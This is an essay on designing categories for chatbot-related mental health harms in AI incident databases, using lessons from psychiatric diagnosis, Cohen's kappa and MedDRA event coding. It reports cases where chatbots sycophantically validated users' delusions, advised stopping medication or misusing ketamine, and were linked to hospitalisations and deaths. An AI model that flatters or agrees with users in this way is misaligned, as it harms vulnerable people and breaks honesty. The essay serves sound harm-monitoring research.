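# Building a taxonomy of mental health harms for AI incident reporting

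## What AI incident databases record, and why mental health harms blur in them

An AI incident database is a public collection of accounts of harm in which an AI system allegedly played a part. Entries include collisions involving self-driving cars, fraud with cloned voices, and people who lost touch with reality or died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. Few laws require anyone to report such events, so the databases depend largely on the news. Two of them supply most of the public record on chatbots and mental health: the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

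A conversational chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that writes each reply based on the conversation so far. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from AI companions with a persona, such as Replika, and from voice assistants such as Siri.

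Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because developers tune models on people's ratings of replies, and people often rate agreement above correction. In most conversations the result is a poor answer, but when someone has begun to suspect a hidden message in everyday events, an agreeing reply can seem to confirm it. The user then states the belief more firmly, and that message becomes part of the text the model works from. The OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026), an AIM entry about research at MIT and Stanford, describes this loop as a "delusion spiral" and links it to suicides. A language model wrote that summary from news coverage, so it is weak evidence about the suicides. Sycophancy is a property of the chatbot's replies that may help cause a health harm, rather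 than a health harm itself.

### From news story to database entry

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other document to AIID, which calls it a report. A human editor then attaches the report to an incident, the database's own short account of an event. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The database records these allegations but does not rule on them. A system counts as implicated unless the specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The definition includes psychological harm. A false or offensive chatbot reply is not enough by itself, so editors look for something further, such as reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury.

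AIM processes news articles automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then repeat these steps on the individual articles, and the majority result becomes the label. Another model uses three of the articles to write a title and summary and assign a harm type and severity. Finally, software finds the ten most similar summaries already in AIM, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

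The two methods can count the same death differently. Suppose a suicide leads to a lawsuit eight months later. Under AIID's rules, the lawsuit is another report on the existing incident. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in AIM than in AIID.

The databases also define an incident differently. The OECD requires actual harm and calls a situation that could plausibly lead to harm a hazard. AIID counts near harms as incidents and calls hazards "issues". They broadly agree that an incident is an event in which an AI system's development or use has allegedly led to harm, and that a hazard is a situation that could lead to harm. AIM does not always apply this distinction. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior*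 (2026) covers a study in which researchers from New York and London tested five chatbots on simulated psychosis scenarios. No deluded user was involved, so the finding is a hazard under the OECD's own definitions, but the automated explanation describes the use of one chatbot, Grok, as having "directly led to harm".

A composite report is a single database entry about many people or events, such as a company statistic or a trend story. The OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025) combines the case of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself with the separate case of a teenager who died by suicide. (The title mentions two deaths, but the summary describes three.) The AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users* page lists as single incidents both the death of one 16-year-old (Incident 1192) and an entry based largely on an OpenAI estimate that hundreds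 of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal ideation or emotional dependence (Incident 1253).

Atherton and McGregor now steer editors away from this. They usually prefer separate incidents where distinct victims or dates are independently documented, and they classify aggregate studies without identifiable cases as issues rather than incidents. But they allow a broad record alongside narrower ones. Their rules also date from October 2026, after editors had created many of the chatbot records.

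### Incident 1106

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* bundles several users' cases into one record about chatbots that allegedly reinforced delusional thinking between March and June 2025. Four press articles support it, three from Futurism and one from the New York Times. The record has a single date, 13 June 2025, which is later than the death it includes.

| Who | What reportedly happened | What kind of fact this is |
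|---|---|---|
| Eugene Torres | Followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and isolate himself | Risky behaviour after chatbot advice |
| Alexander Taylor | Police killed him in April, after he had asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity | A death with police as the immediate cause |
| One user | Police arrested the user for domestic violence linked to escalating mystical beliefs | Alleged violence against someone else |
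| Several users | Underwent involuntary psychiatric commitment | A clinical response, which implies serious illness without naming it |
| Other users | Received advice to stop taking their medication | Something a chatbot produced; the description leaves open who stopped and what followed |

These are different kinds of facts. Being committed to hospital shows how ill a person was, while advice to stop medication is something the software did, and a person who ignored it may not have been harmed. The rows may also overlap, since the person who was arrested could be one of those committed.

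The list of harmed parties does not show the number of people either. The list includes Torres, Taylor, an "Allyson" and an "Andrew" whose surnames the editors withheld, and the overlapping groups of ChatGPT users, OpenAI users and unnamed Copilot users. The description does not connect Allyson or Andrew with any event. Tallies by company or product are also distorted, because the record has fourteen tags for people, groups, companies and systems and adds one incident to the tally of each, as the AI Incident Database's *Therapy chatbots* page shows. AIID keeps a separate record for a single autistic user who went to hospital after ChatGPT reportedly validated a faster-than-light theory. That record describes one person's delusional episode and counts as one incident, just as 1106 does.

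### What the label "Overreliance and unsafe use" can tell a reader

Incident 1106 has a machine-assigned label, "5.1. Overreliance and unsafe use", which falls under human-computer interaction in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that assigns these labels. The tool sends the reports on each incident to a version of Anthropic's Claude, which summarises them and picks a category. A second request produces severity ratings.

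The classification shows that the trouble arose between people and a product already in use, and that the harm was unintended. That is enough to separate incident 1106 from a deepfake scam or a biased hiring tool. Someone looking for reading on troubled relationships with chatbots could reasonably start by filtering on this classification.

The label is of little use beyond that. The AI Incident Database defines 5.1 as covering users who anthropomorphise, trust or rely on AI systems in ways that lead to dependence or inappropriate relationships with them, along with harm from inappropriate use in critical situations such as a medical emergency. This definition combines a habit of mind, a way of using the product and an outcome, and it does not mention delusion, psychosis or suicide. From the label alone, a reader cannot tell whether anyone in incident 1106 was psychotic or dependent on the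 chatbot, how many people were involved, or whether they had been ill before. The reader also cannot tell which behaviour of the chatbot mattered, which is probably the most serious gap because different behaviours need different remedies. Advice to stop medication calls for work on how a model handles medical questions, while weeks of agreement with a mystical belief point to sycophancy in long conversations.

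Other labels in the same scheme would also fit. "Exposure to toxic content" includes harmful advice, which covers the ketamine. "False or misleading information" covers inaccurate beliefs that lead to physical or emotional harm. The scheme also has a category for "loss of consensus reality", though it was written with filter bubbles and politics in mind, and another for loss of human agency. A careful second reader could defend choosing any of the first three.

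The misfit arises because the MIT scheme sorts types of risk, while policymakers often want types of harm, as Mylius points out. His tool therefore adds severity scores for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, but not psychological harm. AIID's editors can therefore admit a case because someone suffered psychological injury, yet the tool has no category for scoring that injury. One could be added, since the ten categories derive from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* allows for new harm types. The scores would still be unreliable. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more variation in the qualitative categories, where psychological harm would surely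 fall.

AIM does have a heading for psychological harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists "psychological" as a harm type beside physical, reputational, economic and others, but doesn't divide it further. The OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025) has "Psychological" as its harm type, which is accurate but not specific. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Fatal Incidents* covers suicide, homicide, psychosis and emotional dependence together, under "Psychological" and "Physical (death)". The framework also uses the word "overreliance", but for one of the ways an AI system can be linked to an incident, alongside "direct cause" and "contributing factor". The other database uses the word for a kind of risk, so pooling the two databases on it would mix risks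 with causal links.

Some of the difficulty lies in the events themselves, so better labels would not remove it all. Unlike a car collision, which has a clear time, place and physical damage, a delusion can grow over months and thousands of messages, in a person who may already have been unwell. The first outsider to notice is often a relative. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events over slow, diffuse ones. A user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot will therefore probably be recorded only if something dramatic follows, or as one anonymous case in a trend story.

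### What medicines monitoring offers

In pharmacovigilance, drug regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. They distinguish adverse events from adverse reactions. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence after exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. If a woman falls and breaks her wrist a week after starting a new blood pressure tablet, that is an adverse event. It is also an adverse reaction if someone at least suspects that the tablet contributed, perhaps by making her faint. This distinction lets people record an event before they argue about its cause. AIID's but-for test instead requires an editor to judge cause before a record exists, and in a composite such as 1106 that one judgment covers every case.

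Pharmacovigilance relies heavily on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of adverse events from patients, relatives, clinicians or companies. Each usually describes one patient's experience, whereas a report in AIID is a document, and eight of them can describe one death. A single spontaneous report seldom proves anything. Several that describe the same unusual event after the same product may amount to a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between product and event, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof. Detecting signals depends on consistent filing, because ten cases of liver failure scattered across ten vague headings will go unnoticed. Chatbot incidents need consistent filing too, although the parallel has limits. A tablet has a fixed composition, whereas an AI product can change substantially under the same brand name, as Atherton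 and McGregor caution.

Any category for mental health harms should therefore be clear enough that two people who read the same account separately would file the event the same way, and specific enough that people could use the resulting count to decide what to investigate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists what people want from incident information: preventing repeats, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work, and estimating risks for insurance. A rising count of "overreliance" would help with few of these because it could reflect more dependence, more delusions, or more trend stories.

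A harm label should be both easy to agree on and useful to investigators, but these two aims conflict. Readers would almost always agree on when to apply a label as broad as "harm involving a chatbot", but it would give an investigator no idea where to begin. "Grandiose delusion reinforced by sycophantic replies in a user with no previous illness" is specific enough to guide an investigation, but few news stories contain enough detail for two readers to agree that it applies.

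## What psychiatry learned about defining disorders

Psychiatrists have faced the same conflict for more than a century. Most mental disorders have no blood test or scan that settles the diagnosis, so clinicians rely on what patients say, how they behave and what relatives remember. In the 1890s the German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin gave more weight to what happened to patients over time. If two patients heard similar voices and feared similar plots, but one deteriorated over the years while the other recovered between episodes, he diagnosed the first with dementia praecox, which psychiatrists later renamed schizophrenia, and the second with manic-depressive insanity. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, date this division to 1898 and add that by 1920 Kraepelin no longer thought the evidence supported such a strict division.

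Grouping disorders by their course requires following patients over time. Many news stories about chatbot users end with the hospital admission, so the reader never learns whether the delusion went away within a week or was the start of a long illness.

### One label, two countries

By the mid-1950s psychoanalysts ran nearly every American psychiatry department, and many of them thought conventional diagnosis could harm patients. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* (Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy, 2010) describes studies from 1949 onwards in which two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than chance. At the end of a 1953 conference on evaluating treatments, participants admitted that nobody could tell whether the treatments worked, because the field had no standard criteria for diagnosis or outcome.

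According to 1961 figures cited in *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, first hospital admissions for schizophrenia were about 50% more common in the United States than in England and Wales, while first admissions for manic-depressive psychosis were nine times as common in England and Wales as in the United States. The gap could have reflected a real difference between the populations, which would have given researchers an important clue to the causes of both illnesses, or only a difference in how doctors diagnosed patients.

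The US-UK Diagnostic Project tried to find out which. Cooper and colleagues (1969) had the project's own team diagnose consecutive admissions to one hospital in each country. The team's diagnoses differed less between the countries than the hospitals' diagnoses did, so much of the gap came from how doctors used the diagnostic terms, though there were also some real differences between the patients. *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders* (Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues, 1970) then compared patients from New York and London. Leaving aside addiction and organic disease, New York staff tended to diagnose all kinds of patients with schizophrenia, while London staff divided similar patients between schizophrenia and mood disorders.

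In *Diagnostic criteria of American and British psychiatrists*, Kendell, Cooper and colleagues (1971) showed psychiatrists in both countries the same videotaped interviews with eight people, so differences between patients could not explain differences in diagnosis. The two groups disagreed sharply on some of the eight, and the American idea of schizophrenia included much of what British psychiatrists called depression, mania, neurosis or personality disorder.

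The same thing could easily happen with chatbot incidents. If one database shows three times as many cases of psychosis as another, differences between the coders may explain more of the gap than differences between the chatbots. Database editors can apply the project's remedy with little effort by giving both teams of coders the same accounts and comparing the results.

### Five tests and a checklist

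A small group at Washington University in St. Louis had never accepted the psychoanalysts' view of diagnosis. Two of its members, Robins and Guze (1970), in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness*, proposed five kinds of evidence for deciding whether a diagnosis picks out a real illness. Psychiatrists now usually call these validators. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, spell them out:

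1. Clinical description, which covers the symptoms, the kinds of people affected and the usual triggers.
2. Laboratory studies, including psychological tests, X-rays and post-mortem findings.
3. Delimitation from other disorders, by means of criteria that rule a patient out.
4. Follow-up studies, which check among other things whether patients keep the same diagnosis.
5. Family studies, which check whether the disorder runs in families.

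Robins and Guze applied this scheme to schizophrenia. Follow-up and family studies both separated patients with a poor prognosis from those with a good one, and Robins and Guze concluded that the good-prognosis patients had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia.

The scheme has since shown some weaknesses. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* (2009) points out that no laboratory finding is specific to any psychiatric disorder, that patients with one disorder usually have others, and that a person's diagnosis often changes over the years. The validators can also conflict. For example, family history may support one definition and treatment response another. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, argues that someone must then decide which evidence matters more, and that the data do not determine the answer.

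The St. Louis group's other contribution was the checklist. In 1967 a trainee, John Feighner, suggested a review of the best papers on diagnosis. Six people met over about nine months and turned the review into written criteria for 14 disorders, published in 1972. Until then the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), had offered short descriptions, usually without such criteria. Under the Feighner criteria, a definite diagnosis of depression required low mood and at least five of eight listed symptoms.

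The group arrived at its cut-off of five symptoms by starting from a 1957 paper that required six out of ten. When someone later asked Cassidy, the paper's lead author, why it required six, the answer was "It sounded about right." Kendler, Muñoz and Murphy acknowledge that nobody had tested the new cut-off either, or the rule that schizophrenia must have lasted six months.

The group's reasons for dropping items are more useful than its numbers. Constipation had been on the 1957 list, and Robins removed it because most constipated people are not depressed. The criteria for alcoholism left out how much and how often a person drank. Earlier work by Guze and colleagues had found those answers hard to trust, and removing them did not change the diagnosis in any of 96 cases. The final criteria focused on the damage drinking had done to a person's life. This precedent is probably a reason for caution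 about defining chatbot dependence by hours of use. Robins had also introduced an "undiagnosed" category for patients whose records did not support choosing a diagnosis.

Robert Spitzer, who led work on the third edition of the DSM, visited St. Louis about six times in the early 1970s. That edition, DSM-III (1980), extended explicit criteria to the whole manual. It also avoided theories about causes, so that a psychoanalyst and a biologist could apply the same entry. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025), the task force knew that agreement between clinicians would not prove the categories right, but it put agreement first and hoped that proof would follow.

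### Reliability, validity and kappa

A diagnostic category is reliable if raters agree on when it applies, and valid if it picks out something real and useful, though Kendell and Jablensky prefer to treat usefulness as a separate property. A category can be reliable without being valid. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever: two doctors can agree on who has one, but patients with fevers do not all have the same disease. It is much harder for a category to be valid without being reliable, because if raters cannot agree on who belongs in a group, researchers cannot learn much about what its members have in common.

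The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, but this can be very flattering. Two people who both answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if they never read the cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed, and Pₑ is the proportion on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each rater used each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

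Suppose two coders read the same 200 incident reports and mark whether each describes psychosis. The numbers here are invented.

| | Coder B: psychosis | Coder B: no psychosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: psychosis | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Coder A: no psychosis | 6 | 186 | 192 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 188 of the 200 reports, or 94%. Each coder finds psychosis in 4% of reports, so by chance they would both say "psychosis" in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of reports and both say "no psychosis" in 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum of these, 0.9232, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about 0.22.

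If each coder had found psychosis in half the reports, the same twelve disagreements would give a Pₑ of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.88. Real data can show a similar gap. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (2026) discusses two examiners who made a yes-or-no breeding judgement on each of 60 eyes. They agreed on 88%, almost always on "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rebalancing the answers while keeping agreement at 88% raised kappa to 0.77.

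Some statisticians regard this as a defect in kappa, but I think the low figure is more useful for incident reports because it better reflects agreement on the cases that decide the count. At least one coder marked 14 reports as psychosis, and both marked only two of them. The 186 easy negatives add very little. Still, kappa is unstable when events are rare. If the coders had settled just two of their disagreements as psychosis, one from each side, it would have risen from 0.22 to 0.42. A database should therefore publish the whole table for each category, since an overall figure can hide poor agreement in one category when agreement in the others is good.

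### What clinicians achieve with the patient in the room

Before the DSM-5 came out in 2013, Regier and colleagues tested its criteria at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, and completed a computerised checklist of symptoms. For diagnoses tested at several centres, the table gives the pooled kappa.

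| Diagnosis | Kappa | Results at individual centres |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.75 and 0.34 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.50 and 0.39 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | One centre |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | From 0.13 to 0.42 at four centres |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One centre |
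| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | −0.004 | 0.19 and −0.04 |
| Non-suicidal self-injury (young people) | −0.03 | One centre |

Regier and colleagues use a generous scale, calling values from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and from 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, note that in the 1970s Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss accepted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory. None of the pooled results in this table is that high.

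Rarity explains only some of the low values. About 3% of the young patients had non-suicidal self-injury, whereas more than 40% of patients at the two PTSD centres had PTSD. But borderline personality disorder affected only about 4% of patients in Toronto and still had a value of 0.75, while depression affected 36% in Houston and had a value of 0.25.

Overlap between disorders seems to reduce agreement between clinicians considerably. One clinician may record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol problems in the same patient, while a colleague attributes everything to PTSD, so they agree on PTSD but not on the other three. Severity matters too. For a new childhood diagnosis of persistent irritability with outbursts of rage, kappa was 0.49 at a centre with mainly inpatients, but 0.06 and 0.11 at two with mainly outpatients. Incident coders will probably see the same pattern, with better agreement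 on people in hospital than on people who are starting to get worse.

Two of the trials tested diagnoses close to those a chatbot taxonomy needs, but both were too small to be conclusive. A proposed diagnosis for mild, early psychotic symptoms scored 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.81. Non-suicidal self-injury scored 0.77 at one centre, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.99, and −0.03 at the other.

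All of these clinicians could ask questions. Boberg and colleagues tested something closer to an incident coder's position by sending written cases to 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries. Each doctor received two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows for many raters who each see only some of the cases. Two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More experienced doctors did no better.

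Accuracy varied widely around the average. For the bipolar case, 94% of doctors gave the intended diagnosis. For one case written to meet the criteria for schizophrenia, only 37% chose schizophrenia, while 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder. Boberg and colleagues suspect that doctors focused on the most striking feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to the psychotic symptoms that should have determined the diagnosis. A coder reading about a man who has fallen in love with a chatbot and also believes it is a goddess could make a similar mistake.

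Coders for an incident database might score higher than 0.48 if they had written rules and only a few categories, since the researchers did not tell the doctors to work through the criteria. But every case in the study contained enough information for a diagnosis, which is rarely true of a news story.

### What the categories should be made of

Good agreement does not settle what to group together. The psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers separated the form of an experience from its content. The form is the kind of experience it is, such as a memory or a hallucination, and the content is what it is about. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) uses his example of a white mouse, which a person can imagine, remember, see or hallucinate. The content is the same each time, but only the hallucination suggests illness.

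Content is usually the easier of the two to read in a document, and it is a poor guide to illness. Nielsen and Osler point out that a conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, in delusional disorder and in Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Likewise, "my chatbot is conscious" might be a delusion, a philosophical opinion or part of a game. A taxonomy that files all three together because they mention AI would repeat New York's mistake with schizophrenia. (Whether "AI psychosis" names a distinct illness at all is a separate dispute.)

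People who build classifications also disagree about whether to merge similar conditions, as "lumpers" prefer, or separate them, as "splitters" do. Lumping tends to improve reliability. DSM-5 merged several autism diagnoses into one, and the merged diagnosis reached a kappa of 0.69. Its attempt to add a mixed anxiety-depressive disorder failed because clinicians could not tell it from depression or anxiety. Boberg and colleagues likewise say that their agreement would have been lower if they had not grouped related diagnoses.

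A database can merge detailed categories later, but it cannot recover details from incidents recorded only as "psychological harm." DSM-III lost information in a related way by letting severe diagnoses override milder ones, so a patient with schizophrenia would not also be diagnosed with panic disorder. A large community survey showed how much useful information these exclusions discarded, and later editions dropped many of them.

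Another option is to measure degrees instead of using sharp categories. DSM-5 does this in part for alcohol use disorder, where two of eleven symptoms count as mild, four as moderate and six as severe. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), which a consortium of researchers introduced in 2017, goes much further. It uses statistics on which symptoms occur together to arrange them in levels, from narrow symptoms to broad groups such as "internalising" problems, which include depression and anxiety. A person has a position on each scale and need not be classed as having or not having a disorder.

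The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), from the US National Institute of Mental Health, start from basic functions such as the response to threat. Researchers measure these functions through genes, brain activity and behaviour in people with any diagnosis or none.

RDoC offers little to someone working from a newspaper article, because the measurements it needs do not exist. HiTOP's levels are more useful, since a coder could record "suspicious beliefs" without choosing a disorder. However, its scales require detailed questioning, and counting events in a database still requires a cutoff. The severity scores that Mylius's tool assigns to incidents already show how unreliable a scale can be when the ratings are based only on text.

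### When the label changes the people

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that psychiatric categories are unusually unstable because people, unlike minerals, react to how they are classified. After experts describe a type of person, people who receive the label learn what it is supposed to involve, and doctors and relatives treat them accordingly. Some of the people labeled start to see themselves differently and change their behavior, until the original description no longer fits and the experts revise it. Hacking called this a looping effect.

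Multiple personality was his best-known example. Psychiatrists had recorded few cases before the 1970s. As the diagnosis became famous, therapists looked for it and patients learned how people with it were expected to behave. Cases rose into the thousands, and the number of personalities per patient also rose.

A label for chatbot-related harm could affect the reports it is meant to classify in at least two ways. Someone who has read about "AI psychosis" may describe an illness in those terms and give the chatbot a central role, which would raise the count. Nielsen and Osler worry that people will instead hide their experiences from relatives and clinicians for fear of seeming psychotic, which would lower the count and delay help.

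One objection is that labels may change how people describe an illness while leaving the illness much as it was. Persecutory delusions about machines offer some support for this, since they have persisted through two centuries of new machines and diagnostic labels. Nielsen and Osler cite James Tilly Matthews, who believed in 1810 that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. A rise in cases after a label becomes famous may also mean that doctors are noticing people they used to miss.

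The objection seems strong for severe psychosis and weaker for milder states, such as attachment or a changed outlook, which depend more on how people understand themselves. Even where the objection holds, a label can affect incident counts, because it can change what people choose to report without changing the illness. Editors should at least record when a term entered wide use and when their own definitions changed, so that readers do not mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in harm.

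### What an incident coder can borrow

Several of psychiatry's practices apply directly to AI incident reporting. Each category needs written criteria for including and excluding cases, and coders should test those criteria on the same accounts before anyone publishes a count. Events need an "undetermined" option, as Robins's patients did, and coders should be able to give one event several codes. Any cut-off should be labeled provisional, because it may have no better basis than Cassidy's.

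Other rules assume that the person applying them meets the patient, which an incident coder never does. A clinician who suspects a delusion can offer another explanation and see how the patient responds. Ruling out drugs, a brain disease or an earlier illness takes tests and medical records, and follow-up requires the patient to come back. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the trial results, says that a single interview is often not enough to diagnose depression.

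Checklists such as "five of eight symptoms" fail for incident reports because they require information that the reports often omit. A clinician can ask about all eight symptoms in an interview, but a newspaper may mention only three because the reporter asked about three or the family wanted the rest kept private. If the coder treats unmentioned symptoms as absent, the longest articles will produce the most diagnoses. A form for incident reports therefore has to separate symptoms reported as absent from symptoms not mentioned, and each category should rest on a few facts that documents commonly contain.

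Coders sometimes have evidence that few psychiatrists ever had. A chat log can preserve months of a person's own dated messages, written before anyone suggested a diagnosis. It can show when a belief first appeared and whether the user or the chatbot raised it. The log is weaker evidence of form, because people also type things to a chatbot that they do not believe.

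## Event coding: how an account becomes a countable term

People who report side effects seldom use medical language. Three patients with the same symptom might write "queasy", "sick to my stomach" and "nausea", and a search for any one of these phrases would miss the other two. Medicines safety staff therefore give each event an event code, a standard term under which they file the free-text account. Most take their codes from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). Regulators and drug companies developed it in the 1990s because they had been using several dictionaries, and converting data between them risked losing or distorting some of it.

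### From "queasy" to a count

Oracle's *Code an adverse event term*, a manual for drug safety software, uses "queasy" as an example of a patient's wording. The coder keeps that wording on file and picks the closest entry from the most detailed of MedDRA's five levels.

| Level | Entry for "queasy" | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Feeling queasy | Matches the words people use |
| Preferred term | Nausea | Names a single medical concept |
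| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | Groups closely related concepts |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | Forms a broader group |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | Forms the broadest group, often a part of the body |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term. Each lowest level term belongs to one preferred term, and the higher groups follow automatically. Analysts often count preferred terms. MedDRA version 24.1 had more than 25,000 preferred terms, according to slides from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2025).

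A preferred term in MedDRA can belong to several system organ classes. Pneumonia, for example, is both an infection and a lung problem. The *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), from MedDRA MSSO, which maintains the dictionary, explains that each preferred term has one primary class so that a table covering all the classes counts it once. A chatbot database would need a similar rule if coders could give one event several codes and the editors published a total.

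The guide also warns that MedDRA is not a taxonomy and that some parts are much more detailed than others. Most terms have a name and a place in the hierarchy but no criteria, so two coders can both choose "Delusion" while disagreeing about what a delusion is. An event code therefore serves a different purpose from a case definition, which is the written criteria an event must meet to count in a category.

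### Only what the reporter said

*Introduction to MedDRA* (Sharma, 2021) teaches coders to record the reported words without interpreting them. If a patient mentions chest pain, sweating and breathlessness, the coder enters those three symptoms and not a heart attack, however likely one seems. Once a diagnosis is in the database, nobody can easily tell whether a doctor made it or a coder guessed it. Death and hospital admission are usually outcomes of an event, so coders record them in a separate field.

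Here is an invented message from a woman about her brother, with the codes that a careful MedDRA coder might choose.

| Her words | What the coder could enter | What the code leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "He hasn't slept properly for three weeks" | "Insomnia" or another sleep term | How long it has lasted |
| "He says the chatbot chose him to save the world" | A vague term such as "Thinking abnormal" | What he believes, and that it involves a chatbot |
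| "It keeps telling him he's right" | Nothing | The chatbot's behaviour |
| "He's on it until five every morning" | Nothing, unless the coder assumes a compulsion | The amount of use |
| "He stopped his tablets because it told him to" | A term for stopping treatment | The advice behind the decision |
| "The hospital kept him in on Sunday" | Usually an outcome, not an event | Why the hospital admitted him |

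MedDRA works fairly well for the man's symptoms, but it has no term for what the chatbot did. It has terms for product faults, such as "Device failure", but a chatbot that agrees with its user has not broken down. Drug reports have separate fields for the product, the dose and the dates, and chatbot reports would need equivalents.

The second row is more troubling because the brother is left out of a count of delusions when his sister doesn't use the word "delusion". Under the strict rule, the count depends partly on the vocabulary of whoever writes the report, which publicity about "AI psychosis" can change. If coders supplied the diagnosis themselves, the count would instead depend on how willing each coder was to diagnose a stranger. The strict rule at least keeps the original words on file, so a later reader can apply a case definition to them.

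MedDRA's maintainers can add missing terms quickly. Version 23.0, released on 1 March 2020, had no terms for COVID-19. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) describes how the maintainers released 68 new terms on 19 April, outside the usual twice-yearly schedule. Any user can request a term, and the dictionary may also support other products regulated in at least one region, such as food and cosmetics. Terms for chatbot harms are therefore conceivable, if regulators want them. However, each update can change how older data are classified. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) cites a comparison of two early versions in which 38 of 436 lowest level terms, or 9%, had moved to a different preferred term or organ class. A database therefore has to record which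 version its coders used.

### How often coders agree

Schroll and colleagues searched for studies that compared coders and found only one. In that study, two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA separately coded 260 events from a clinical trial and chose different preferred terms for 12% of them. At a higher level of the hierarchy they differed on about 5%, so many of the mismatches were between neighbouring terms. With thousands of terms available, two coders would rarely agree by chance, so a correction such as kappa would change these figures very little.

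Ambiguous reports are much harder to code. In *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®* (2025), 26 Norwegian drug safety officers coded 11 reports chosen for their ambiguity. Only 36% of their answers matched the standard coding exactly. In 30% they substituted one term for another, and in 18% they left something out. Officers also had trouble turning everyday language into medical terms. They sometimes left details out because they were already thinking about what had caused the event. An incident coder who doubts that chatbots can worsen psychosis might similarly leave out psychotic symptoms unintentionally.

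*Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information* gives a much more favorable figure. A reviewer from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checked codes already assigned to patients' own descriptions of their health and judged 97% of 3,234 codes appropriate. But many of the descriptions were short and clear, and it is easier to accept someone else's code than to arrive at the same one independently. Messages like the sister's are more like the Norwegian reports than these descriptions.

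### Gathering scattered terms

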